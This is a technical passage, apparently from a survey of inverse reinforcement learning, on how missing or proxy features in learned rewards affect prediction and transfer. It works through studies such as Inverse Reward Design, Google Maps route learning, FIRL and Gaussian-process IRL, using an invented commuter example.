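Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a more cautious way to use a reward in a new environment. They consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants, given the environment she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the feature expectations of a robot that follows the written weights w̃ in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the model makes the probability that she writes w̃ proportional to

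exp(β w·φ̃).

β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over w. No training trajectory crosses lava, so a large penalty on lava is as consistent with the written reward as no penalty.

The exact calculation sums over every reward she might have written. One approximation replaces that sum with the normalizing constant from maximum entropy IRL. The method then amounts to running IRL on β imaginary demonstrations with feature counts φ̃, so the same reasoning applies to a reward learned from real demonstrations.

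To plan, the robot draws a sample of weights from this distribution and maximizes its reward under the worst of them. The zero point of the features matters because an action whose features are all 0 scores 0 under every weight, so it looks safe whether or not it is. The researchers got the best results by measuring features relative to their average in training.

The training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the cautious robot had a feature for lava, it avoided lava much better than a robot that maximized the written reward directly. In another test, readings from two sensors matched in training but conflicted on lava, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava when the written reward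 was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could label a lava cell as the target before the robot reasoned about it.

Whether this would help the commuter depends on what the learner can observe. Suppose it observes both the river and trucks, but every route in the old town had either both good features (the river and no trucks) or neither. The learner could infer from her choices that the two weights add up to ln 9, but not how to divide that total between them. In the new town, a route with only one good feature is worth zero or less under some divisions, while the route with both is worth ln 9 under all of them. A cautious planner would therefore take the truck-free route with both.

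Caution doesn't help a learner that has no truck feature. After a thousand trips in the old town, every plausible weight favours river routes, and a river road with trucks looks the same to the learner as one without them. Lava, by contrast, was detectable because its readings differed from those of dirt and grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work unless the robot considers some reward close to the true one. Their example is terrain described by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would represent the true reward well. They also note that a robot planning for the worst case will avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the written reward is linear in features specified in advance.

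### One reward for every environment

Another approach is to collect demonstrations in several environments and look for a single reward that explains them all. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most new information. An environment is more informative the more strongly optimal behaviour there depends on the weights.

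If the true reward is linear in the known features, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n recorded trajectories, regardless of how many environments there are. In any other environment, the loss has an additional term for reward weights that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. More demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce this term.

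They tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The learner recorded 100 trajectories in ten varied environments, and the researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.126 when the learner chose environments actively from the start, 0.196 when it only cycled through them, and 0.244 when it stayed in one. In 100 random mazes, active choice needed only 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal, because her aimless wandering showed that all the cells she could reach were equally good. But in all these experiments, every state-action pair had its own feature, so the true reward was always within the feature span.

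An appendix covers "misspecified" experts, who act on slightly wrong weights. A wrong β is one example, since it amounts to rescaling the weights. The appendix assumes that some reward in the class, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The loss is then at most a constant times the sum of the usual term, which shrinks with more demonstrations, and the expert's own loss under the true reward, which does not.

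The two weight vectors count as close only if the distance between them, multiplied by a constant that grows with the square of the episode length, is at most 1. With the experiments' settings, that constant is 202,000, so the vectors could be only about 0.000005 apart, even though each can have a length of 1. The constant comes from a worst-case argument, and the researchers found that another condition based on it was conservative in practice, so the result may hold more widely than the proof shows.

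An omitted feature can also change the best weights on the remaining features from one environment to another. In the new town, the commuter takes river routes on 26% of trips, so the best river weight changes from 1.05 to −1.05, and no single weight works in both towns.

The active rule wouldn't detect this either. The information it uses depends only on the observed features, and both towns have five river routes and five others. The rule therefore gives a trip in the new town the same information value as another trip in the old one, and the extra term for new environments is zero. Yet by the researchers' own measure of loss, which includes an entropy bonus, the weight learned in the old town has a loss of 0.31 there and 0.95 in the new town, where random choice would have a loss of 0.51.

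Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume one shared reward, although theirs can be any function of the recorded state and action. If the recorded state doesn't include trucks, no such function can explain the commuter's choices in both towns. To transfer the reward to a new environment, they solve for it and the new environment's action values together. This makes the result less sensitive to errors in the first environment than estimating the reward and then planning with it. But they prove that both procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, so the joint method only reduces sampling error.

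If a learner records equal numbers of trips in the two towns, half of the trips follow river routes, and the best single weight on the river is 0. This is the commuter's true weight, so the river no longer serves as a proxy. But the learner has no feature for trucks, so it assigns all ten routes the same reward and takes a truck-free one half the time in either town.

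## How well have hand-chosen features explained real human behaviour?

Researchers can calculate what a learner loses when they know the true reward, as they do for an invented commuter. Nobody knows the true reward of real drivers or pedestrians, so researchers hold back some of the recorded behaviour and measure how well the fitted reward predicts it. If a richer reward predicts better than a weighted sum of features, the weighted sum was missing something that affects behaviour. The better prediction doesn't show whether the missing thing was a preference, or whether the richer reward has captured it.

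### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

In an early field study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. The model calculated a cost for each road segment from features such as the type of road and the number of lanes. Ziebart and colleagues describe the model as capturing the "underlying reasons" for people's actions, but their three tests measured how well it predicted the driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination given part of a route.

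*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a much larger study, with 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. The features of each segment include its predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

- a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each region and about 3,900 weights worldwide
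- a small neural network that takes the same features as inputs, with 144,000 parameters worldwide
- one extra parameter for every road segment, 360 million in all, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero

The starting point was a score that engineers had tuned by hand, equal to travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas. A route counts as a match only if it is identical to the one the person took. Log-loss, where lower is better, applies only to models that assign every route a probability.

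| Reward | Cars: exact match | Cars: log-loss | Two-wheelers: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | – | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 3.93 | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 3.59 | 50.0% |
| Per-segment parameters | 49.3% | 26.75 | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus per-segment parameters | 50.3% | 2.88 | 55.6% |

The headline gains of about 16% for cars worldwide and 24% for two-wheelers compare the richest reward with the hand-tuned one. Compared with the weighted sum, the richest reward matches 10.5% more car trips, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. The neural network accounts for only 0.7 of those points, and the per-segment parameters account for the other 4.

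Interactions like that between rain and expressways therefore seem to matter little here, at least among the features Google recorded and as far as a small network could find them. The weighted sum fails mostly because the features leave out something about particular roads. Learning what is missing from behaviour takes a lot of data. The training trips include roughly 11 billion segment visits, or about 30 for each per-segment parameter.

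The weighted sum's log-loss is 1.05 nats per trip higher than that of the richest reward. No model can predict drivers better than their own choice probabilities would, so the weighted sum's divergence from the drivers, which measures its misspecification, is at least 1.05 nats per trip. This bound is 16 times the figure in the coffee example, but only about 0.01 nats per segment.

Per-segment parameters alone match more routes than the weighted sum but have a far worse log-loss. This may be because they correct individual roads without rescaling the hand-tuned score, whose scale plays the role of β. If the scale is too large, the model gives its top-ranked route too much probability, and the log-loss is high whenever a driver takes another.

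### What the per-segment parameters correct

Many of the largest per-segment parameters corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road, so the learner gave it a large positive parameter that cancelled the penalty for private roads. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the learner gave it a large negative parameter. A gate in Syracuse is closed only occasionally, so a single parameter there averages over open and closed days.

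These drivers may have had ordinary preferences, since they could see the road while the learner had a wrong feature value. But the researchers chose their additional examples by looking for the largest parameters, where map errors are likely to show up. Smaller parameters could reflect real preferences. The researchers list hills, safety and scenery among the things that travellers trade off, but none of these is among the features they name. The parameter for a scenic road would absorb the effect of a wrong speed limit as well as the effect of the scenery.

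The difference matters when the map changes. Suppose the map wrongly adds a penalty of 10 to a 12-minute lane that the commuter uses, and the learner cancels it with a parameter of +10. If someone then corrects the map, the lane's score rises from −12 to −2, and a planner would choose it over a road that takes three minutes. A parameter for one street also doesn't help score a street that opens next year. The study's test doesn't measure either problem, because the training and validation trips come from the same two weeks on the same roads.

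The researchers tested whether rewards carry over between places by applying the reward learned in each region to the others. Accuracy fell, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. Another explanation is that the weights stand in for features the model leaves out. If main roads carry heavy trucks in only one of two regions and the model has no feature for trucks, drivers with the same dislike of trucks would produce different weights on main roads.

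### Why half the trips don't match

Even the richest reward failed to reproduce half of the car trips exactly, but the share of exact matches doesn't measure how much of what drivers want the reward captured. A planner that returns one route for each pair of endpoints can match at most the share of trips that follow the most popular route between them. If a commuter takes the bridge three days in four, even a planner using her exact reward can match at most 75% of her trips.

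Some of the remaining gap must come from traffic. The learner had only travel times predicted from historical traffic, while drivers respond to current jams. Per-segment parameters can't correct for this because the jams aren't there every day. The learner can only treat the resulting detours as noise, as with the roadworks that moved at random.

Google Maps collected the trips while people were using its navigation mode, so many drivers were presumably following a route that the app had suggested. A reward fitted to these trips may therefore reflect the app's recommendations as well as the drivers' preferences. The researchers acknowledge that their policy will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, but they attribute this to noisy and suboptimal routes in the data.

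### Adding a feature to a model of driving

Cost functions for automated driving usually combine criteria such as comfort, safety and efficiency. In 2020 Naumann, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka used IRL on recorded behaviour to examine how suitable such functions are for explaining and imitating human driving. Other researchers have tested this by adding one feature and checking whether the fit improves.

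*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tested whether a feature for courtesy towards other drivers helps explain human driving. The researchers took 153 recorded left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, fitted a linear cost to 100 of them, and tested it on the other 53. The cost with the courtesy feature reproduced the human driving better than the cost without it, and they took this as support for the hypothesis that people are courteous.

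Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, also studied highway lane changes. They fitted two maximum entropy rewards, one with a feature for how unpredictable the surrounding cars are and one without. The reward with the feature produced trajectories closer to the human ones.

Both results show that the shorter feature list left something out, but they are weaker evidence about what it was. In the ten-route example, adding the river feature removes a third of the model's divergence from the commuter's choices. That improvement would persist on any number of new trips in the same town, even though she doesn't care about the river. Likewise, a driver who just likes to leave a lot of room could look both courteous and wary of unpredictable cars.

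The same objection applies to the intensive-care experiment described earlier. The clinical variables improved its predictions, but that doesn't show which of them the clinicians were weighing.

### One reward for many drivers

A weighted sum can also fit badly because the data mix people with different weights. Suppose half of a town's drivers care only about minutes and the other half only about tolls, with a weight of −1 in each case. They have three routes:

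| Minutes | Toll | Trips by all drivers | Single fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $6 | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 17 | $3 | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | $0 | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Every driver's reward lies in the feature span, but the drivers average 17 minutes and $3, the same as if they chose routes at random. The fitted model therefore gives every route the same reward and predicts the middle route seven times as often as people take it. An analyst might conclude that the model needs a nonlinear reward that penalizes compromises, when the data should have been split instead.

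*Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) criticises most traditional IRL methods for assuming that a single cost function generated all the behaviour in a dataset. Its method learns a distribution over cost functions instead. The paper reports that this method expresses the diversity of real driving better, and that the driving styles it extracts match how participants in a user study interpreted them.

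One person's weights may also vary between situations. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) object that designers often use the same reward in every driving situation, and they train a neural network that predicts a new reward function as the surroundings change. Differences between drivers and between situations could explain much of a poor linear fit even if no feature is missing. Separating these two effects requires several trips by each driver in each kind of situation.

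*HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for generating realistic traffic scenarios, still uses a fixed weighted sum of features, which it fits to human driving with maximum entropy IRL. It can't sum over every trajectory a car might follow, so it compares each human trajectory with a limited number of generated ones that start from the same state. The weights therefore depend on which alternatives it generates as well as on the drivers.

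### Do the features matter more than the algorithm?

In the Google Maps data, the choice of reward mattered much more than the choice among probabilistic IRL methods. With the weighted sum, maximum entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL each matched 45.2% of car trips, and the researchers' own method matched 45.5%. With the richest reward, all three scored about 5 percentage points higher and were again within half a point of each other. The researchers' method assumes that a driver chooses noisily among all routes for the next few steps (ten worked best) and then follows the best route to the destination. The researchers suggest that it does slightly better because people plan in roughly this way.

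The exception was maximum margin planning, which searches for a reward that makes the driver's route score higher than every alternative and does not model noise in drivers' choices. With a weighted sum of features, it matched 42.4% of car trips, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned score did.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) also tested a margin method in its driving experiments. Maximum entropy IRL was only marginally better, and both methods produced more human-like plans than weights that an expert had tuned by hand. Learning the weights mattered more than which of the two methods was used to learn them. However, all three versions used the same kind of cost function, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether its features were the right ones.

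Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, noted that researchers typically chose features ad hoc, without systematically testing alternatives. In large-scale simulations, they compared two IRL methods and several feature sets, judging the resulting navigation by objective and subjective measures. These simulations can show how a feature set changes a robot's behaviour among simulated pedestrians, but not how well the features explain the way real people walk.

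### Two rewards for the same people

If good prediction meant that a learner had recovered people's preferences, two methods that learn from the same people should arrive at similar rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) checks this for 52 participants in a pedestrian task. The researchers trained a standard version of adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by trying to distinguish human behaviour from the learner's, and a version that lets foresight vary with the state.

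For each participant, they calculated the correlation between the two learned rewards over all five actions in every state. In states held back from training, rewards from the two methods agreed less with each other than rewards from the same method trained with different random seeds. The choice of method therefore affected the learned reward in a way that random variation in training doesn't explain.

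This doesn't prove that the two rewards imply different preferences. A simple correlation can be low even when two rewards differ only by shaping. If foresight works like a discount factor, the two methods may also have needed different rewards to explain the same choices, as in the earlier example of a slightly wrong discount factor. The rewards could then lead to the same behaviour in the original task but different behaviour in a new one. A more informative test would plan with both rewards in a changed environment and compare the plans with what the same 52 people do there.

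## How can missing features be built from demonstrations alone?

When a richer reward predicts people's behaviour better than a weighted sum of features, the designer may want to know which features the sum lacked. Several methods try to build those features from the demonstrations. The designer supplies a long list of raw properties, such as a car's speed or its distance from the nearest police vehicle, and the learner searches for functions of them that explain the expert's choices.

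### Fitting a tree to a reward

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with yes-or-no properties of the state and an expert whom they assume to be optimal. Their algorithm, FIRL, begins with no features at all and alternates between two steps:

1. Find a reward that makes the expert's recorded actions optimal and lies as close as possible to the span of the current features.
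2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. The tree asks yes-or-no questions about the raw properties and gives a single number to all the states that reach the same leaf. Each leaf then becomes a feature, equal to 1 in the states that reach it and 0 elsewhere.

Step 1 is a quadratic program that solves for the reward R(s) and the long-run value V(s) of every state. It minimizes the squared distance between R and the nearest weighted sum of the current features, subject to linear constraints. These constraints require the recorded action in each state to achieve V(s) and no other action to exceed it. The recorded actions must also beat the others by a margin, because otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy every constraint.

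To see one iteration, suppose the commuter wants a route with both a coffee shop and parking. She has eight routes of equal length, one for each combination of coffee shop, parking and river. She always takes one of the two with a shop and parking, and sometimes it's the one along the river. There are no features yet, so step 1 looks for the smallest reward under which those two routes tie and beat the other six by at least 1.

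| Coffee shop | Parking | Routes | Reward from step 1 | Leaf of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 3/4 | shop and parking |
| yes | no | 2 | −1/4 | shop, no parking |
| no | yes | 2 | −1/4 | no shop |
| no | no | 2 | −1/4 | no shop |

In step 2, the tree's squared error starts at 1.5. Splitting the routes by river would not reduce it, but splitting by coffee shop reduces it to 1, and then splitting the routes with a shop by parking reduces it to 0. One of the tree's three leaves is the product feature the learner lacked. In later rounds, step 1 measures distance from weighted sums of these leaves, so the reward departs from such sums only where the recorded actions require it.

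The learner found the right feature here, but the demonstrations were equally consistent with the alternatives. A commuter who separately values a shop at 2 and parking at 1 would also always take a route with both. Her reward is an ordinary weighted sum, but her demonstrations would give the same constraints, and the learner would build the same features. The algorithm chose the conjunction because it gives the smallest reward that fits. The two commuters could be distinguished only on a morning when both of the usual routes were closed.

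Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert drives fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars. Neither preference is a weighted sum of speed, lane and police features. These are the results for the lawful expert:

| Learner | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
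| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random actions | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The share of wrong actions captures little of the difference between the methods. Maximum margin planning chose the wrong action only 4 percentage points more often than FIRL, but its car drove at barely more than the lowest speed. The results for the outlaw were similar. Conjunctions of the supplied properties define both experts' rewards, so the test shows that FIRL can find such conjunctions among many irrelevant properties, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of preferences.

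FIRL's main weakness is that it assumes the expert is optimal. If the commuter takes one wrong turn, step 1 must find a reward that makes that turn the best choice, and the next tree may add a leaf to fit it.

### A reward with a kernel

A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the optimal expert with the noisy one from maximum entropy IRL. In this method the reward can be almost any smooth function of the supplied features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′:

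k(x, x′) = v · exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here v is the overall variance of the reward, and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If λᵢ is 0, the reward can't depend on feature i, and if it is large, two states that differ in feature i can have very different rewards. The learner selects features by fitting the λs, without building a list of conjunctions.

The learner chooses rewards for a limited set of states, which includes every state in the demonstrations and some random ones, and the kernel interpolates the rewards of the rest. The learner adjusts the chosen rewards and the λs to maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions under the maximum entropy model plus the log-probability of the rewards and λs under the Gaussian process, which is higher when the reward is simple. Fitting a single wrong turn with a more complicated reward usually lowers the second term more than it raises the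 first, so the learner treats the turn as noise.

The kernel also determines what the learner assumes about combinations that it has never seen. Suppose it knows the reward for three of the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, and let ρ be the correlation that the kernel gives to states that differ in only one of them. The process then predicts that

R(11) = ρR(10) + ρR(01) − ρ²R(00)

When ρ is close to 1, this is the same prediction a weighted sum would make, and smaller values of ρ shrink it towards zero. For the commuter who hates expressways only in the rain, the other three rewards are all 0, so the prediction is 0 for every ρ, but the true reward is −4. The process also gives a variance for each prediction. Levine and colleagues use only the average prediction, but they suggest that a planner could avoid states with high variance or ask the expert for demonstrations there.

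They tested the method in "object worlds", grids of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects in random places. The reward is positive within 3 cells of one colour and 2 cells of another, negative within 3 cells of the first colour only, and zero elsewhere. With at least 16 example paths of eight steps each, the learned rewards performed as well as the true reward, and they carried over to new worlds with the objects in different places. Performance held up as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, even though 12 colours give 768 yes-or-no features, almost all of them irrelevant. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more examples but could not represent the reward. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward because it made the noisy expert's mistakes optimal.

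In a highway test where the expert slowed down near police, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than the other methods on the road where it had learned, as long as the features were yes-or-no properties. It was much better on new roads. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the wrong features. The learner that rewarded river roads because they had no trucks had the same problem. The results were similar with recordings of people driving under the same rule.

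The researchers say they chose these tasks to be hard for weighted sums, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are already known. The simulated experts also chose actions according to the model the learner assumed. The likelihood has several peaks, so the more flexible version of the kernel needed random restarts to find a good peak reliably.

### Conjunctions with a prior

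A Gaussian process gives a reward for each state but no list of features for a designer to read. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to explicit conjunctions of raw properties while still assuming that the expert acts noisily. Their prior over sets of conjunctions doesn't fix the number of conjunctions in advance, and it favours sets that use few raw properties. Their algorithm randomly adds, removes and negates properties, keeping each change with a probability that depends on how well the resulting features explain the demonstrations.

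The object world gives a reward of 1 for being near both colours, −2 for being near only the first, and 0 otherwise. The interaction contrast is 3, so any weighted sum of the two proximity features must differ from the true reward by at least 3/4 in at least one case. FIRL built 21 features, while the learner built four and gave the two largest weights to the correct conjunctions, 8.61 for "near both" and −11.53 for "near the first but not the second". The other two features involved a third colour that has no effect on the true reward. Near that colour, the learned penalty for being close to only the first colour grew from about 11 to about 19.

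Choi and Kim also fitted 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, on a map with 20,531 road segments.

| Method | Correct turns | Share of distance on the right roads |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, supplied properties | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights from a simple count of what drivers used | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Bayesian IRL, supplied properties | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian IRL, learned conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

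The last two rows give the fairest estimate of the gain from conjunctions, 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on distance. Six of the nine learned features were single properties, such as a hard left turn. This fits the Google Maps result, where letting a network combine the recorded features helped much less than adding a parameter for each road.

Features built from demonstrations can still be proxies. One learned feature penalizes roads with a speed limit above 40 mph. Choi and Kim explain that drivers seldom used fast roads because the trips averaged only 2.27 miles. The penalty is therefore probably a proxy for trip length, and a planner that applied it to a trip across the state would avoid highways.

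### Adding the feature that matches worst

Boosting builds a reward by adding one simple function at a time. To choose the next function, suppose the current reward is R and the learner adds a small multiple of some function h. In maximum entropy IRL, the average log-probability of the demonstrations then changes at a rate of

Σ (η_E(s) − η_R(s)) h(s)

where η_E and η_R are the occupancy measures of the expert and of the model fitted to R. This sum is the expert's expectation of h minus the model's. The best function of a given size to add is therefore the one with the most badly violated feature match. A function that the learner has already fitted has a gap of zero, so it can't be chosen again until other changes disturb the match. The gradient check described earlier tested one candidate feature at a time, and boosting runs the same test over a whole family of candidates.

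The commuter who likes to have exactly one colleague in the car shows why the choice of family matters. If the family contains only single questions, such as "does the route pass Ana's house?", every gap is zero and boosting stops at once. If it contains trees that combine two questions, it includes the function that equals 1 for exactly one passenger and −1 otherwise. She takes a one-passenger route on 90% of trips, so her average for that function is 0.8, while a model with no reward averages 0. Giving the function a weight of ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10 closes the gap and reproduces her choice frequencies exactly.

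In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) applied this idea to maximum margin planning, which compares the expert's route with a single rival, the route the planner currently prefers when routes earn a bonus for differing from the expert's. Each round trains a classifier to tell the states on the two routes apart, adds the classifier as a new feature and refits the weights. In *Learning to search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) developed a family of such methods and used them for legged walking, grasping and outdoor navigation. The navigation study covered hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over rough natural terrain.

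Boosting did not help in Levine and colleagues' highway experiment. When learning from the lawful expert, the boosted planner chose the wrong action 27.2% of the time, against 27.0% without boosting, and drove just as slowly. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant properties. They then started the planner with only one feature, which they knew to be relevant, and let boosting add the rest. Its average speed then matched the expert's at 2.41, but it sometimes sped in the right lane, which the expert avoids. They attribute this to each classifier being trained on only two paths, whereas FIRL's optimization step takes account of every state. Two paths differ in many ways by chance, and a classifier may pick up any of these differences.

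Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid solving the MDP in each round. Their learner keeps a score q(s,a) for each action and picks the action with the highest score. In each round it does the following:

1. In every state that the expert visited, find the action with the highest score, after adding a bonus of 1 to each action that the expert didn't take.
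2. Train a small decision tree to output 1 for those actions and −1 for the expert's.
3. Subtract a multiple of the tree from the score.

This method also corrects the worst mismatch, but it matches actions in the states the expert visited and ignores where those actions lead. To account for those consequences, Piot and colleagues use the reward implied by a score q, which is q(s,a) minus γ times the best score in the next state. They penalize the absolute size of this reward on recorded transitions, which biases the learner toward rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere.

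On a simulated highway where the expert likes speed and dislikes collisions and leaving the road, a score built from 30 trees did about as well as an IRL method with 3,645 supplied features. Both learners also had 100 short recordings of random driving. Without these, the IRL method did much worse because its planner failed to converge. The penalty on the implied reward helped a great deal when the random recordings were available. But a score is harder to transfer than a reward because it includes the consequences of actions on the original roads, so a designer would have to extract the implied reward before using it elsewhere.

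### Neural networks as feature builders

Deep maximum entropy IRL replaces the weighted sum with a neural network R_θ(s), where θ stands for all the network's parameters. The gradient of the average log-probability is

Σ (η_E(s) − η_θ(s)) ∇R_θ(s)

The first factor is the difference in occupancy between the expert and the current model. The second is the ordinary gradient of the network's output, so standard training software can pass the difference back through the layers.

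In most such networks, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it, and these outputs are the learned features. The gradient for a last-layer weight is the expert's expectation of the corresponding feature minus the model's, as in linear IRL. The gradient for a parameter inside a unit combines the difference between the expert's and the model's occupancies with the unit's weight and the sensitivity of its output to that parameter. Training therefore changes the features and their weights together, based on where the expert's visits differ from the model's.

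In the example of the two colleagues, let a be 1 if the route passes Ana's house and b be 1 if it passes Ben's. A unit that computes max(0, a − b) equals 1 only on the route that passes Ana's house but not Ben's. The commuter takes that route 20 percentage points more often than the model predicts, so training raises the unit's weight. With a second unit that computes max(0, b − a) and a weight of ln 9 on each, the network represents her reward exactly. But a unit that is linear in a and b over all four routes receives no training signal, because the model already matches her averages for a and b. Whether training succeeds can therefore depend on how the units are initialized.

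Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) object to learning rewards directly from raw states because a robot must learn which features matter and how to combine them at the same time. The occupancy difference is the only signal for learning both. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) argues that neural rewards are hard to inspect or amend. Its method automatically selects a compact set of state features and builds an explicit reward from them. The paper tests this method on simulated control tasks with many continuous state variables.

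Adversarial methods use the same mismatch by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The optimal classifier's log-odds for a state are ln(η_E(s)/η(s)), where η_E and η are the expert's and learner's occupancy measures. The learner can use these log-odds as a reward for visiting states it visits less often than the expert does. They shrink as the learner improves and are 0 everywhere once the two occupancy measures are equal, so the final classifier provides no reward that can be reused in a new environment.

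*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares adversarial methods with the older maximum causal entropy IRL, which keeps one global reward and solves for the best policy after every change to it. Adversarial methods instead use a local reward, based on the previous policy's behaviour, and take only a few steps towards maximizing it. Both procedures have the same solution, but the adversarial one doesn't optimize the reward along the way. The paper's own method updates the reward explicitly, as maximum causal entropy IRL does, but changes the policy only locally each time.

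### What the inputs and the demonstrations must contain

Trees, kernels and networks all compute the reward from the raw properties that the designer supplies, so they give the same reward to any two states with the same properties. Choi and Kim call it a "small assumption" that the supplied properties include everything that might matter to the expert. This assumption fails for the commuter who avoids trucks if the learner records only whether a route follows the river. Even the most flexible reward then has only two values, and a weighted sum can already produce any two values.

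Adding the route's location as a raw property would let the learner give each road its own reward. This would get around the problem in one town, but the rewards, like Google's per-segment parameters, would not carry over to other roads.

The demonstrations must also include choices in which the missing feature varied. If every route in the records had trucks, or none did, truck-free routes would have no higher or lower occupancy than the model predicts, so there would be no mismatch from which to build the feature. Combinations of features, such as an expressway in the rain, must also vary.

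Even choices in which the feature varied may provide little information about how much it matters. Suppose the commuter could have driven past the school on each of 100 trips and never did. If the alternative was otherwise equal and β = 1, this rules out a dislike weaker than about 3.5 at the 5% level, but it can't distinguish 4 from 40. Lee, Choi and Oh observe that most IRL methods lack information near low-reward regions because good demonstrators avoid them. Their learner, also a Gaussian process, accepts negative demonstrations that show what not to do, so somebody has to enter those regions on purpose or describe what would happen there.

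## How can people supply the missing features?

When the commuter takes a longer route to avoid a school, her choice also reflects how much she minds extra time and tolls. The learner has to infer both what matters to her and how much from the same few choices. She could make this easier by separately showing it what "near a school" means. It would then only have to learn from her ordinary trips how much weight to give that feature.

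### Tracing a feature from high to low

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, apply this idea to a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until someone pushes it aside. The robot estimates β from the push. If β falls below a threshold, the robot treats the push as a sign of a missing feature and does the following:

1. Ask for "feature traces". For each one, the person puts the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.
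2. Train a small neural network φ to give each state on a trace a higher value than the states that come after it.
3. Add φ to the list of features with a weight of 0.
4. Return to the original push, change the weight on φ to account for it, and plan a new path.

Step 2 uses the logit model again, but for one feature instead of the whole reward. The probability that state s ranks above state s′ is

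exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and training maximizes the probability of the rankings that the traces imply. A trace of 31 states implies 465 rankings, so ten traces imply 4,650, although these are far from independent.

Rankings within a trace don't show how one trace compares with another, so the training also pushes the starting points of all the traces towards the same value, and likewise the end points. Ten traces provide only 90 of these equal-value pairs, so the researchers include each one five times and multiply its weight by ten to give them about the same total weight as the ranking pairs. This method assumes that every trace runs from where the feature is strongest to where it is absent. When such a trace is awkward to give, the person can rate the feature at each end from 0 to 10.

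In step 4, the robot changes only the weight on the new feature. If an older feature already has a proxy weight, that weight stays until a later correction changes it.

A person can teach the robot a feature without naming it, but the feature must be a function of what the robot already records. The network's 27 inputs were the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it, including the laptop. The commuter could teach "near a school" by driving away from a school gate, but the learner could use that feature in another town only if its map showed the schools there.

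### How well the tracing works

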